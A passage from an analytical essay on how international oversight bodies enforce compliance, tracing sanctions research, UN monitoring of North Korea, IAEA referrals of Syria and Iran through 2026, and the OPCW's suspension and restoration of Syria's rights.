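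In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five. By his account, force settled 18 of the others, and in eight the target never made the concession. Six did not meet his definition of economic sanctions, mostly because they were trade disputes, and three were unclear. This leaves a success rate of about 4 per cent. Elliott replied that she and her co-authors had measured how much sanctions contributed alongside other pressure, and had never claimed that they worked alone. Both numbers can be right because they measure different things, but Pape's is more relevant to an oversight body with no army.

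Counts like these leave out threats that worked before anyone imposed sanctions, so they may understate what a credible threat can do.

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of scholars led by Thomas Biersteker, studied only UN sanctions aimed at particular people, firms or goods. It divided them into about 60 episodes and judged each against three purposes: changing the target's behaviour, limiting what it could do, and sending a clear signal about a broken rule. The sanctions changed behaviour in only about 10 per cent of episodes, but achieved each of the other two purposes in just over a quarter. Overall, they were effective about 22 per cent of the time. Other measures, such as negotiations, always accompanied the sanctions.

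Sanctions on North Korea fit this pattern. They have not persuaded it to disarm, but they have made its weapons harder to pay for. Such sanctions work only while somebody is watching for smuggling.

### Monitoring without the UN

From 2009 a UN panel of experts monitored the sanctions on North Korea and reported to the Council on who was breaking them. Its later reports covered North Korean arms shipments to Russia. In March 2024 Russia, which had wanted time limits on the sanctions themselves, vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

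The sanctions remained in force, and the Council's committee still maintains the list of people and firms they cover. It amended an entry as recently as 13 November 2026, according to a UN notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026). But the body that could report in the UN's name who was breaking the sanctions no longer exists.

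In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to replace the panel. It published its first report in May 2025, thirteen months after the panel closed, and another that October on cybercrime and IT workers. MSMT's latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are still working in at least 17 other countries, although the Council had ordered every country to send them home by 2019. It estimates that they earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

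China hosts 20,000 to 70,000 of these workers and Russia 15,000 to 30,000, together about 98 per cent of the total. Both countries voted for the ban in 2017. The report also alleges that Russia disguises workers as students and that some build military drones. Some workers left China between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new workers arrived in the year to January 2026.

The team has some advantages over the old panel, since no member of the Council can veto it. It warned 35 governments before publishing and printed replies that contained new information. But it relies on its members' intelligence and on public sources, and its highest estimate of the number of North Korean workers overseas is nearly three times its lowest. Its members are the United States and its allies, which makes its findings easier to dismiss. North Korea called it a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces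 MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*).

In October 2026 the eleven countries and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cybercrime and overseas labour (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). Governments can still act on findings from outside the UN, but only within their own markets. A Seoul-based human rights group says North Korea's banned coal exports have rebounded since UN oversight lapsed, with ships running through China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). The timing is consistent with the lapse having contributed to the rebound, but North Korea and Russia also grew much closer over the same period, which would have helped the trade in any case.

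### Syria's reactor

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in September 2007. In April 2008, the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, after it had razed the site and put up a new building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli bombs. Syria then refused further visits.

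The agency could have demanded a special inspection, as it had in North Korea. ElBaradei thought there was no obvious legal basis for one, which Findlay calls odd reasoning given the evidence. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, argued that a Syrian refusal would have strengthened the later referral. Instead the agency reported in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and in June the Board found Syria in non-compliance for failing to declare it. Russia voted against, arguing that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The Council took no action.

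Findlay sees a steady loss of unity in the Board's votes, from 31 in favour on Iraq to 28 on North Korea and 17 on Syria. He leaves out the second vote on North Korea, which had 31 in favour. The low Syrian vote may have more to do with the case itself than with declining unity, since Israel had already destroyed the reactor.

After Bashar Assad fell, Syria's new president gave inspectors unrestricted access in June 2025 (Arms Control Today, 2025). In August 2026 inspectors were excavating the site with Syrian help. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the work confirmed its old assessment (Arms Control Today, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). On 9 September 2026, the day it reported Iran, the Board unanimously closed the Syrian case (Eyon, 2026, *Syria welcomes decision adopted by IAEA Board of Governors*).

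Referring Syria to the Security Council neither stopped the reactor, which Israel bombed, nor ended the secrecy about it, which lasted until the government changed. The finding may still have been useful later, because it gave the new government, which wanted to be rid of Assad's legacy, a definite list of questions to answer and a public way to show that it had answered them.

### Two breaches the Board did not report

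South Korea and Egypt both broke their safeguards agreements, and the Board reported neither to the Security Council. South Korean scientists enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors then learned of undeclared uranium work and plutonium experiments going back to around 1980. The government said it had not known about any of it. Agency staff noticed undeclared Egyptian nuclear work, some of it up to 40 years old, in published scientific papers.

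ElBaradei, by then Director General, called the South Korean failures a matter of "serious concern" and the Egyptian ones a matter of "concern". The Board passed no resolution on either country. South Korea had lobbied hard in Washington to avoid being grouped with North Korea and Iran.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department at the time, objected in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009). He pointed out that South Korea had refused requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003, and had earlier refused to acknowledge the plutonium work. In his view the decision set "an unfortunate precedent" that was at least partly political. He also rejected all the excuses made for Egypt, including the age of the work and the small quantities. He has a point about consistency, since Romania had been reported to the Council over 100 milligrams of plutonium.

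ElBaradei drew the opposite lesson, that the agency should treat different degrees of breach differently. The results partly support him. South Korea cooperated fully, and in its report for 2007 the agency concluded that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The agency declared its original questions about Egypt settled in its report for 2008, but by then inspectors had also found traces of highly enriched uranium there. Egypt blamed contaminated transport containers, and Heinonen wrote in 2010 that the matter was still unresolved.

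## Iran, 2002 to 2026: findings, sanctions and air strikes

The IAEA's Board treated South Korea and Egypt leniently. With Iran, it took almost every step available to it, twice, and governments also imposed sanctions, negotiated a deal and carried out two rounds of air strikes. Four indicators help to measure what each step achieved: the number of centrifuges, the enrichment level, the size of the stockpile and how much inspectors could see.

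Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that powers reactors and bombs. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Power reactors usually need 3 to 5 per cent and bombs about 90. The early stages take most of the effort, so a country with uranium at 60 per cent has already done nearly all the work needed to reach 90.

### A suspension without sanctions, 2002 to 2005

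In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. American officials had already known about at least some of them. Inspectors arrived the following February. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) lists the breaches they established, including undeclared uranium imports, secret enrichment tests with centrifuges and lasers, and the separation of some plutonium.

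In October 2003 Britain, France and Germany offered Iran a way to avoid the Security Council. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, cooperate with the investigation and sign an additional protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors look beyond the sites a state has declared. The Board then held off reporting the case to the Council. Iran continued some of the work, so the Europeans negotiated a stricter suspension in November 2004.

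For most of two years, the threat of referral to the Security Council slowed or stopped Iran's enrichment without any UN sanctions. The threat may not have been the only cause, since American troops had just occupied neighboring Iraq.

Iran resumed converting uranium into the material used for enrichment in August 2005, under its newly elected president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005). The Board gave Iran more time before reporting the case. Iran's Foreign Ministry called the vote a product of "pressure by certain powers with excessive ambitions" in its *Statement by the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs on IAEA Resolution* (2005).

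Iran had a legal point, because the finding rested on a report from November 2003, and ElBaradei had since reported that Iran had corrected those breaches. The Board also asked for steps that no treaty required of Iran, such as a renewed suspension. The Board justified its position by citing Iran's long concealment, which had left nobody confident that Iran had declared its whole programme.

### Referral and six resolutions, 2006 to 2013

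In January 2006 Iran announced that it would restart centrifuge research. On 4 February the IAEA Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China in favour. Two days later Iran said it would stop applying the additional protocol, so the referral's first effect was to reduce inspectors' access.

The Security Council first issued a non-binding statement. In July 2006 it legally required Iran to suspend enrichment, and by 2010 it had passed six resolutions, four of which imposed sanctions. Russia and China voted for all six. Despite this unity, Iran did not comply with most of what the resolutions required.

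In April 2006 Iran was enriching uranium to about 3.5 per cent with a single chain of 164 centrifuges. In 2010 it started enriching to 20 per cent. By November 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, and roughly 10,000 were running.

Iran also narrowed what it told the agency. In 2003 it had accepted a rule that a state must submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. In March 2007 it went back to an older rule, which required the information no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, although the safeguards agreement does not let a state make such a change alone. Iran later cited the older rule to defend not disclosing Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, until September 2009. The Board called the silence over Fordow "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations but did not make a formal finding of non-compliance.

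The UN sanctions mostly covered nuclear and missile goods, arms, and named people and firms. US and EU sanctions did much more damage to Iran's economy. The United States threatened to shut foreign banks out of the American financial system if they dealt with Iran's central bank. In 2012 the EU banned imports of Iranian oil, and SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, disconnected many Iranian banks. Oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to a little over 1 million in 2013.

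The referral still contributed to this pressure. The EU adopted its first broad energy sanctions in July 2010, weeks after the Council's last sanctions resolution, and said they carried out that resolution and added to it. European governments would have found the sanctions harder to justify without a finding and a resolution to cite.

### The 2015 deal and its snapback clause

Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in June 2013 after promising to get sanctions lifted. Iran reached an interim deal with six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) that November, and the final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, to a maximum of 3.67 per cent, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas. It also disabled the core of a reactor at Arak that could have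 produced plutonium suitable for weapons, and resumed applying the additional protocol. The earlier UN sanctions ended in January 2016, after the agency confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps.

The deal also ended the original investigation. In December 2015 the agency reported that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suited to coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive. Two weeks later the Board closed the matter, because governments had decided that limiting future enrichment mattered more than a full account of the past.

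Western negotiators had to consider what would happen if Iran cheated after the sanctions had gone. Ordinarily the Council would need a new resolution to bring them back, and Russia or China could veto it. The snapback clause, written into the deal and into Security Council Resolution 2231, turned the veto around:

1. A country taking part in the deal notifies the Council that Iran has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
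2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions relief in place.
3. Any permanent member can veto that resolution.
4. If the Council has not adopted it when the time runs out, the old sanctions return.

Russia and China could therefore veto a resolution against Iran but could not stop the old sanctions from returning. In the formula r + p × s > b, the clause removed the veto's effect on p, the chance that anyone imposes the penalty. But the clause was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

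Only a participant in the deal could use the clause. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and the Council's president replied that its letter had "no legal effect". Most Council members agreed, and the UN secretary-general declined to act on the letter.

### The American withdrawal, 2018 to 2024

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. The IAEA, the EU and the other parties had all reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. Iran kept to the limits for another year and began to exceed them in July 2019.

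Iran cited a paragraph of the deal that let it stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part" if sanctions returned. The Europeans rejected this argument. The American government accepted that the text allowed Iran to do this, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran had no snapback to use against Washington, and its only real remedy was to reduce its own compliance.

In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring that the deal had added. The agency's cameras kept recording for a while, and Iran was to hand over the footage if the deal was revived, but the deal was never revived.

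The agency had meanwhile found traces of processed uranium at three sites that Iran had never declared. It eventually accepted an explanation for one site. For the other two, Iran suggested that sabotage might have caused the contamination. The Board passed five resolutions about these and related questions between June 2020 and November 2024, none of which found non-compliance. After the June 2022 resolution, Iran had the agency remove all the cameras installed under the deal. The day after the November 2024 resolution, Iran announced that it would start up many advanced centrifuges.

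### The finding of 12 June 2025 and the attack of 13 June

On 12 June 2025 the Board found by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate with the investigation was non-compliance. It put off reporting the case to the Council. The United States, Britain, France and Germany described the delay as a "final opportunity" for Iran to answer the agency's questions.

Iran replied the same day that it would open a new enrichment plant and install faster centrifuges at Fordow. It told the agency that the new plant was at Isfahan and ready for inspection. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but never went, because Israel began bombing that day. The United States joined the campaign on 21 June. The final opportunity had lasted less than a day, so nobody knows what it would have produced.

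The finding cannot have caused the attack, since an air campaign on that scale takes far longer than a night to prepare. The finding concerned old traces of nuclear material and Iran's unsatisfactory answers about them, and did not show that Iran was building a bomb. American intelligence agencies judged through 2025 that Iran had not restarted the weapons programme it halted in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs*. In March 2026 Grossi said that the IAEA had no evidence of a structured effort to build weapons.

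A finding can still make an attack easier to justify. On 13 June, supporters of the bombing could cite a resolution passed the day before, which recorded that the agency could not confirm Iran's nuclear programme was entirely peaceful. Libya had feared in 2004 that a finding would be used this way. The Board cannot control this, and a government that expects a finding to lead to bombing has good reason to tell inspectors less.

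### Lost access and returning sanctions, 2025 and 2026

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation. By September the agency no longer knew what had happened to the enriched uranium.

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, seven weeks before the clause expired. The Council did not adopt the resolution that would have continued the sanctions relief. A separate proposal by Russia and China to allow more time needed nine votes in favour. It received four, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The old sanctions returned on 27 September.

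Russia refused to recognise the return of the sanctions. Its envoy had already told the Council that any attempt to revive the old resolutions would be void, according to RFE/RL (2025). The same report quoted Behnam Ben Taleblu, an American critic of Iran's government, who planned to judge the result by whether Western governments could recreate a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions.

*Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reported that Security Council members had to agree unanimously on the experts for the monitoring panel, and failed to do so for a year. The veto of September 2026 then ended the panel's mandate before it had started work. Snapback had stopped Russia and China from blocking the sanctions' return, but they could still obstruct enforcement. The returning sanctions also had less left to restrict, because the United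 States had been limiting Iran's oil trade and banking since 2018.

Iran and the agency had meanwhile come close to restoring some access. On 9 September 2025, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for inspections and for reports on all facilities, including the bombed ones. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding full cooperation and detailed figures on Iran's uranium. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day, blaming snapback and the new resolution.

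The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a wider war in which nuclear sites were also attacked again. The agency stopped almost all its work in the country. On 10 June the Board ordered Iran to account for its nuclear material and allow access, but again did not refer the case, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). That resolution made no new finding of non-compliance. The finding in force is from 12 June 2025, although the Arms Control Association dates it to June 2026.

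### The second referral

The Board reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. This was Iran's first referral in 20 years, although the Board had reported Syria in between. Only slightly fewer members voted in favour than the 27 in 2006, but Russia and China, which had supported the first referral, opposed the second. They joined Iran in a statement that the new referral "lacks a legal basis".

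The Council's Iran sanctions committee was already paralysed when the referral arrived, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). The Council met on 27 October, and Grossi asked Iran to give his inspectors access without further delay. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic.

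On 13 November the agency told its members that it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi was now asking Iran for less than before. The Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported that he urged it to take "incremental steps" towards inspections.

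When the Board met on 19 November, the United States and the three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. Ten weeks after the referral, inspectors had gained no access to the bombed sites.

### Iran's case and the Western reply

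Iran says it cannot open the bombed sites safely and that its safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime. It told the agency in June 2026 that inspections could resume once the war ended, and in November that it could not even discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the lost inspections blamed the victim instead of the aggressor, as Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported. Iran's state broadcaster also carries the charge that Western governments have "weaponized" nuclear oversight. China made a related argument at the UN General Assembly in October, blaming the impasse on the American withdrawal and on two rounds of strikes "in the midst of negotiations",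 according to Global Issues.

The United States and the three European governments reply that nothing technical prevents the visits and that inspectors have long been ready to return. The American ambassador to the agency, speaking for all four, said the referral was needed to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional". The agency says Iran must report in writing, without delay, on the state of the bombed sites and the material in them.

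Danger can be a valid reason for Iran not to open a tunnel, but it doesn't excuse Iran from reporting in writing what it put there. Araghchi has said that the enriched uranium is under the rubble and that Iran has no plan to recover it. If so, Iran could provide a written account with little physical risk. The Cairo agreement also weakens the safety argument, because it covered the bombed sites and Iran ended it over resolutions and sanctions, when no new attack had taken place.

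Iran's fear of another attack is still reasonable. If Iran gave the agency a document showing where the uranium is, Israel and the United States could use it to choose targets. Grossi cannot promise that nobody will bomb a site after an inspector has visited it, and the United States, which took part in the bombing, is among the Western governments asking for access. President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. He is asking for concessions in return, but Iran may also see no other way to get assurances that the agency has no power to give.

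### What each step bought

| Period | Centrifuges | Highest enrichment | Stockpile | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2005, under the European suspension | None enriching | None | Negligible | Declared sites, plus wider access under the additional protocol |
| April 2006, after the first referral | 164 enriching | About 3.5% | Negligible | Declared sites only |
| November 2013, after seven years of UN sanctions | About 19,000 installed | 20% | About 7 tonnes of gas at up to 5%, plus some at 20% | Declared sites only |
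| 2016 to mid-2019, under the deal | At most 5,060 enriching | 3.67% | At most 300 kg of gas | Declared sites, additional protocol and continuous monitoring |
| June 2025, just before the strikes | Far above the limit, many of them faster models | 60% | About 6,650 kg above 2%, including about 440 kg at 60% | Declared sites only |
| November 2026, after the second referral | None known to be running | Unknown | Unknown | Bushehr only |

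The first and fourth rows show the best combination of limits and access, and both describe bargains. Iran avoided a referral in the first and got rid of sanctions in the fourth.

Supporters of sanctions argue that the measures made the second bargain possible, and the timing fits. Iran began secret talks with American officials in Oman in 2012, as the oil and banking sanctions started to hurt, and Rouhani's voters wanted relief. But in 2013 American envoys also told Iran that they would consider accepting limited enrichment on its soil, which Washington had refused for years. Sanctions probably brought Iran into negotiations, and the concession gave it terms it could accept. It isn't clear that either would have been enough alone.

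Critics of sanctions point out that Iran went from 164 centrifuges to about 19,000 while the Council was adding penalties. They can also point out that Iran responded to Board resolutions within days by cutting access or expanding enrichment five times, in 2006, 2022, 2024 and twice in 2025. The capacity view would predict this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that the resolutions caused the expansion. Iran had already restarted uranium conversion before the 2005 finding and centrifuge research before the 2006 referral, and it might have built even faster without sanctions. But Iran clearly used each resolution as an occasion to take a step that it could then offer to reverse.

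The strikes destroyed more enrichment equipment in twelve days than sanctions had removed in two decades. In March 2026 the American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that Iran had not started enriching again. But inspectors can no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent, a stockpile they could measure before June 2025 and enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The world now relies on satellite pictures, intelligence agencies and Iran's own statements, and a small hidden plant would need far fewer centrifuges than Iran had at Natanz.

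This record supports the penalty view more than the others, but Iraq's case had already shown that the view holds only if complying ends the penalty. The United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018 while Iran was keeping its promises, and Iran was attacked in 2025 and 2026 while it was negotiating. If a government expects to suffer s either way, the formula reduces to r > b. Bad publicity alone has never come close to outweighing the value Iran's leaders place on enrichment.

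Banks and oil buyers who feared losing American business also hurt Iran more than the UN's sanctions lists did, and no Security Council vote was needed. But Washington controlled that pressure and could restore it in 2018 against the advice of its European partners. As realists would expect, the United States faced few direct consequences for leaving the nuclear deal, while Iran suffered heavily for leaving it gradually.

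## Chemical weapons: suspending a member's rights

The OPCW's members can vote to suspend a member's rights, and no state can veto the decision. They have used this power once, against Syria in April 2021. Syria had been a member for more than seven years, and the organisation had already tried most of its other tools there.

### From declaration to suspension

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and almost every country has joined it. A new member has 30 days to declare any weapons it holds and the plants that made them. OPCW inspectors then count the weapons and watch the state destroy them. They also visit about 200 commercial chemical plants a year to check that nobody is diverting industrial chemicals to weapons. Routine inspections cover only declared sites.

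Any member that suspects another of hiding a site can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that state's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. As with the snapback clause on Iran, the accused state's allies must win a vote to protect it. No member has requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's 29 years.

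Timing explains some of the reluctance. The accused state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they land, which is long enough to move a few litres of nerve agent, and can cover sensitive equipment once they are inside. If the inspection then found nothing, that would help the accused, and the accuser would have revealed some of its intelligence without gaining anything. Governments may also fear being challenged in return.

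After someone uses a chemical weapon, a member can ask the OPCW to send experts or analyse samples. Its staff cannot act on their own. The Director-General reminded the Council in October 2025 that the secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation" (OPCW, 2025).

Under Article XII, the Conference can suspend a member's rights only after the state has missed a deadline set by the Council and the Council has recommended suspension. The vote requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count. The Conference can also recommend collective measures, which each member is free to adopt or ignore. The Convention forbids expelling a member, which is sensible, since an expelled state would no longer have to let inspectors in.

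### Syria's first disarmament

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States threatened Bashar Assad's government with air strikes. According to Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria's voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'* (2026), Syria joined the Convention under Russian and American pressure and to avert those strikes. It acceded on 14 September. Within two weeks the OPCW's Council set a timetable for destroying the weapons, and the Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2118.

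Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, during the civil war. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous, and plants in several countries had destroyed the rest by January 2016. No later penalty led Assad to make a comparable concession. The episode supports the penalty view, because Assad evidently thought the strikes were likely and damaging enough to give up most of an arsenal. The offer also had a clear end point, since handing over the chemicals removed the threat.

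Syria did not hand over all its chemical weapons. It told the OPCW that it had them at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026), but inspectors later suspected there were more than 100. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* notes that the OPCW has never been able to confirm the declaration. From 2014 Syrian forces also dropped chlorine on opposition-held towns. Chlorine has ordinary industrial uses, so Syria did not have to declare it as a weapon, but the treaty bans using any toxic chemical to kill or injure people in war.

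Resolution 2118 had committed the Security Council to penalties if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons, but imposing those penalties required another vote, which Russia could veto.

### Naming the attackers

The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria had a mandate to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, set up a joint UN-OPCW team to identify those responsible. The team blamed Syrian forces for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for attacks with mustard agent. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on its findings.

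In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. In late October, two days before the joint team reported on the attack, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. The team blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate, on 16 and 17 November. Russia objected that the investigators had never visited the town. They had stayed away because they thought it too dangerous. They relied partly on chemical traces that matched Syria's own stockpile, and a site visit would not have changed that evidence.

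Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW, where nobody has a veto. On 27 June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the members were rewriting the treaty. The dispute continued after the vote, and in 2021 the delegation of Laos told the Conference that it did not regard the creation of a team to identify perpetrators as settled, according to The Trench's *OPCW*.

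The new body, the Investigation and Identification Team, published its first report in April 2020, 29 months after the joint team closed. It had a firmer institutional basis than the coalition that replaced the vetoed panel on North Korea, because a treaty body's members had voted to create it and its staff worked for the OPCW. It looked for "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court would require. In its first three reports, the team blamed the Syrian air force for five attacks: three at Ltamenah in March 2017, one at Saraqib in February 2018 and one at Douma that April, where 43 people died. Russia and Syria cited two former OPCW inspectors who disputed the organisation's account of Douma. The team examined the alternative theories and rejected them. In a fourth report, it blamed Islamic State for an attack in 2015.

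### The suspension and its effect

| Date | Step | Vote (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Conference lets the OPCW name perpetrators in Syria | 82, 24, abstentions not counted |
| April 2020 | Team blames Syria for the Ltamenah attacks | No vote |
| July 2020 | Council gives Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved | 29, 3, 9 |
| April 2021 | Conference suspends Syria's rights | 87, 15, 34 |
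| July 2026 | Council restores Syria's rights | Consensus |

The Council's July 2020 request to Syria needed 28 votes and got 29, with Russia, China and Iran voting against. Syria did not comply within the 90 days allowed, and the Conference suspended its rights. The 87 votes in favour were 85 per cent of those cast. If the 34 abstentions had been counted, the share would have been 64 per cent, and the suspension would have fallen short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

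The penalty was certain but tiny. In the formula, p was 1 and s was close to zero, because Syria lost only its say at a yearly conference where it had already been losing votes. The Security Council took no action of its own. According to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026), the Syrian government was using chemical weapons in a desperate effort to stay in power, so it would be surprising if the suspension had changed its behavior.

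There is little sign that the suspension stopped Syria's chemical attacks. The last attack the team attributed to Syrian forces was at Douma, three years before the suspension, although the United States alleged another in May 2019. The attacks may have ended because the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week after Douma, but American missile strikes after the Khan Shaykhun attack had not prevented Douma. Assad had also retaken the suburbs around Damascus by then, so he had less use for the weapons.

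The suspension was supposed to last until Syria corrected its declaration, but it did even less to bring that about. Inspectors had 19 unanswered questions about the declaration when the Conference voted. In November 2024, weeks before Assad fell, they still had 19, having closed a few and opened a few more. For much of that time, Syria held up talks by refusing a visa to the OPCW's lead technical expert.

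The suspension probably neither helped nor did much damage while Assad was in power. Writers who stress capacity could say that it worsened what cooperation remained, and the visa dispute fits that view, but the talks had produced very little in the seven years before the suspension.

### After Assad

Assad fled in December 2024, and OPCW teams were back in Syria within a few months. Qatar represented Syria at the OPCW in the meantime. In its early 2025 *Statement to the 108th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Britain said it had given more than £1 million to the organisation's Syria fund over the past year. In October 2025 the Council agreed that any remaining chemical weapons should be destroyed faster and on site, whereas the chemicals from 2013 had been sent abroad.

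In May 2026 inspectors visited sites that Assad's government had never declared and found dozens of bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The authorities are investigating suspects, including several former major generals, and at least four of the suspects were on European, British or American sanctions lists, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. Syria's new government then declared to the OPCW another production plant, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents. Libya's new rulers had made a similar disclosure in 2011, after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, about weapons his government had hidden.

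*OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026) reports that Qatar proposed the July 2026 decision restoring Syria's rights, with 66 co-sponsors, a record for the OPCW. The 2021 terms required the Director-General to report first that Syria had taken the necessary measures. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) was on its 150th monthly report on Syria and still listed that judgement among its tasks. The Council cited a "significant change in circumstances" and did not wait for the clean-up to end. This was probably wise. Iraq waited 19 years for its last weapons-related sanctions to be lifted, and a government that sees cooperation rewarded within 19 months has more reason to continue.

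Syria did continue, and in August an OPCW team watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs discovered in May. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, confirmed this to the Security Council on 3 September. It was the first destruction of chemical munitions that the OPCW had verified in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). The bombs were empty, so destroying them removed a means of delivering poison but no poison itself. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that in early November inspectors found what they think is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

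Syria's new government valued its vote, and its ambassador, Mohammad Katoub, called the restoration a message to victims that they were "regaining the rights of their state". But the vote in The Hague was at most a small part of what Syria stood to gain. The government wanted other things far more, above all an end to American and European economic sanctions, and the United States had lifted most of its own in mid-2025.

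### Russia

Russia's case began with two poisonings. In March 2018 somebody attacked Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. At Britain's request, the OPCW confirmed the identity of the poison, but it did not say who used it. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. German doctors treated him in Berlin, and the OPCW confirmed that his blood contained a similar agent.

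Britain could have demanded a challenge inspection in Russia after the Skripal poisoning, but it did not. It persuaded more than 20 other governments to expel Russian officials, about 150 in all. After the attack on Navalny, the European Union and Britain froze the assets of senior Russian officials and of a chemical research institute, and the United States followed in 2021. In October 2021, 45 OPCW members used a treaty procedure that gives a state ten days to answer questions about its compliance. Russia replied within the deadline with questions of its own. It denies responsibility for both poisonings.

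Publicity led to one change in November 2019, when the Conference added Novichok agents to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals. Russia joined the consensus. Every member must now declare any of these chemicals it has, but Russia could avoid declaring anything by denying that it had any. The attack on Navalny took place nine months after the Conference's decision.

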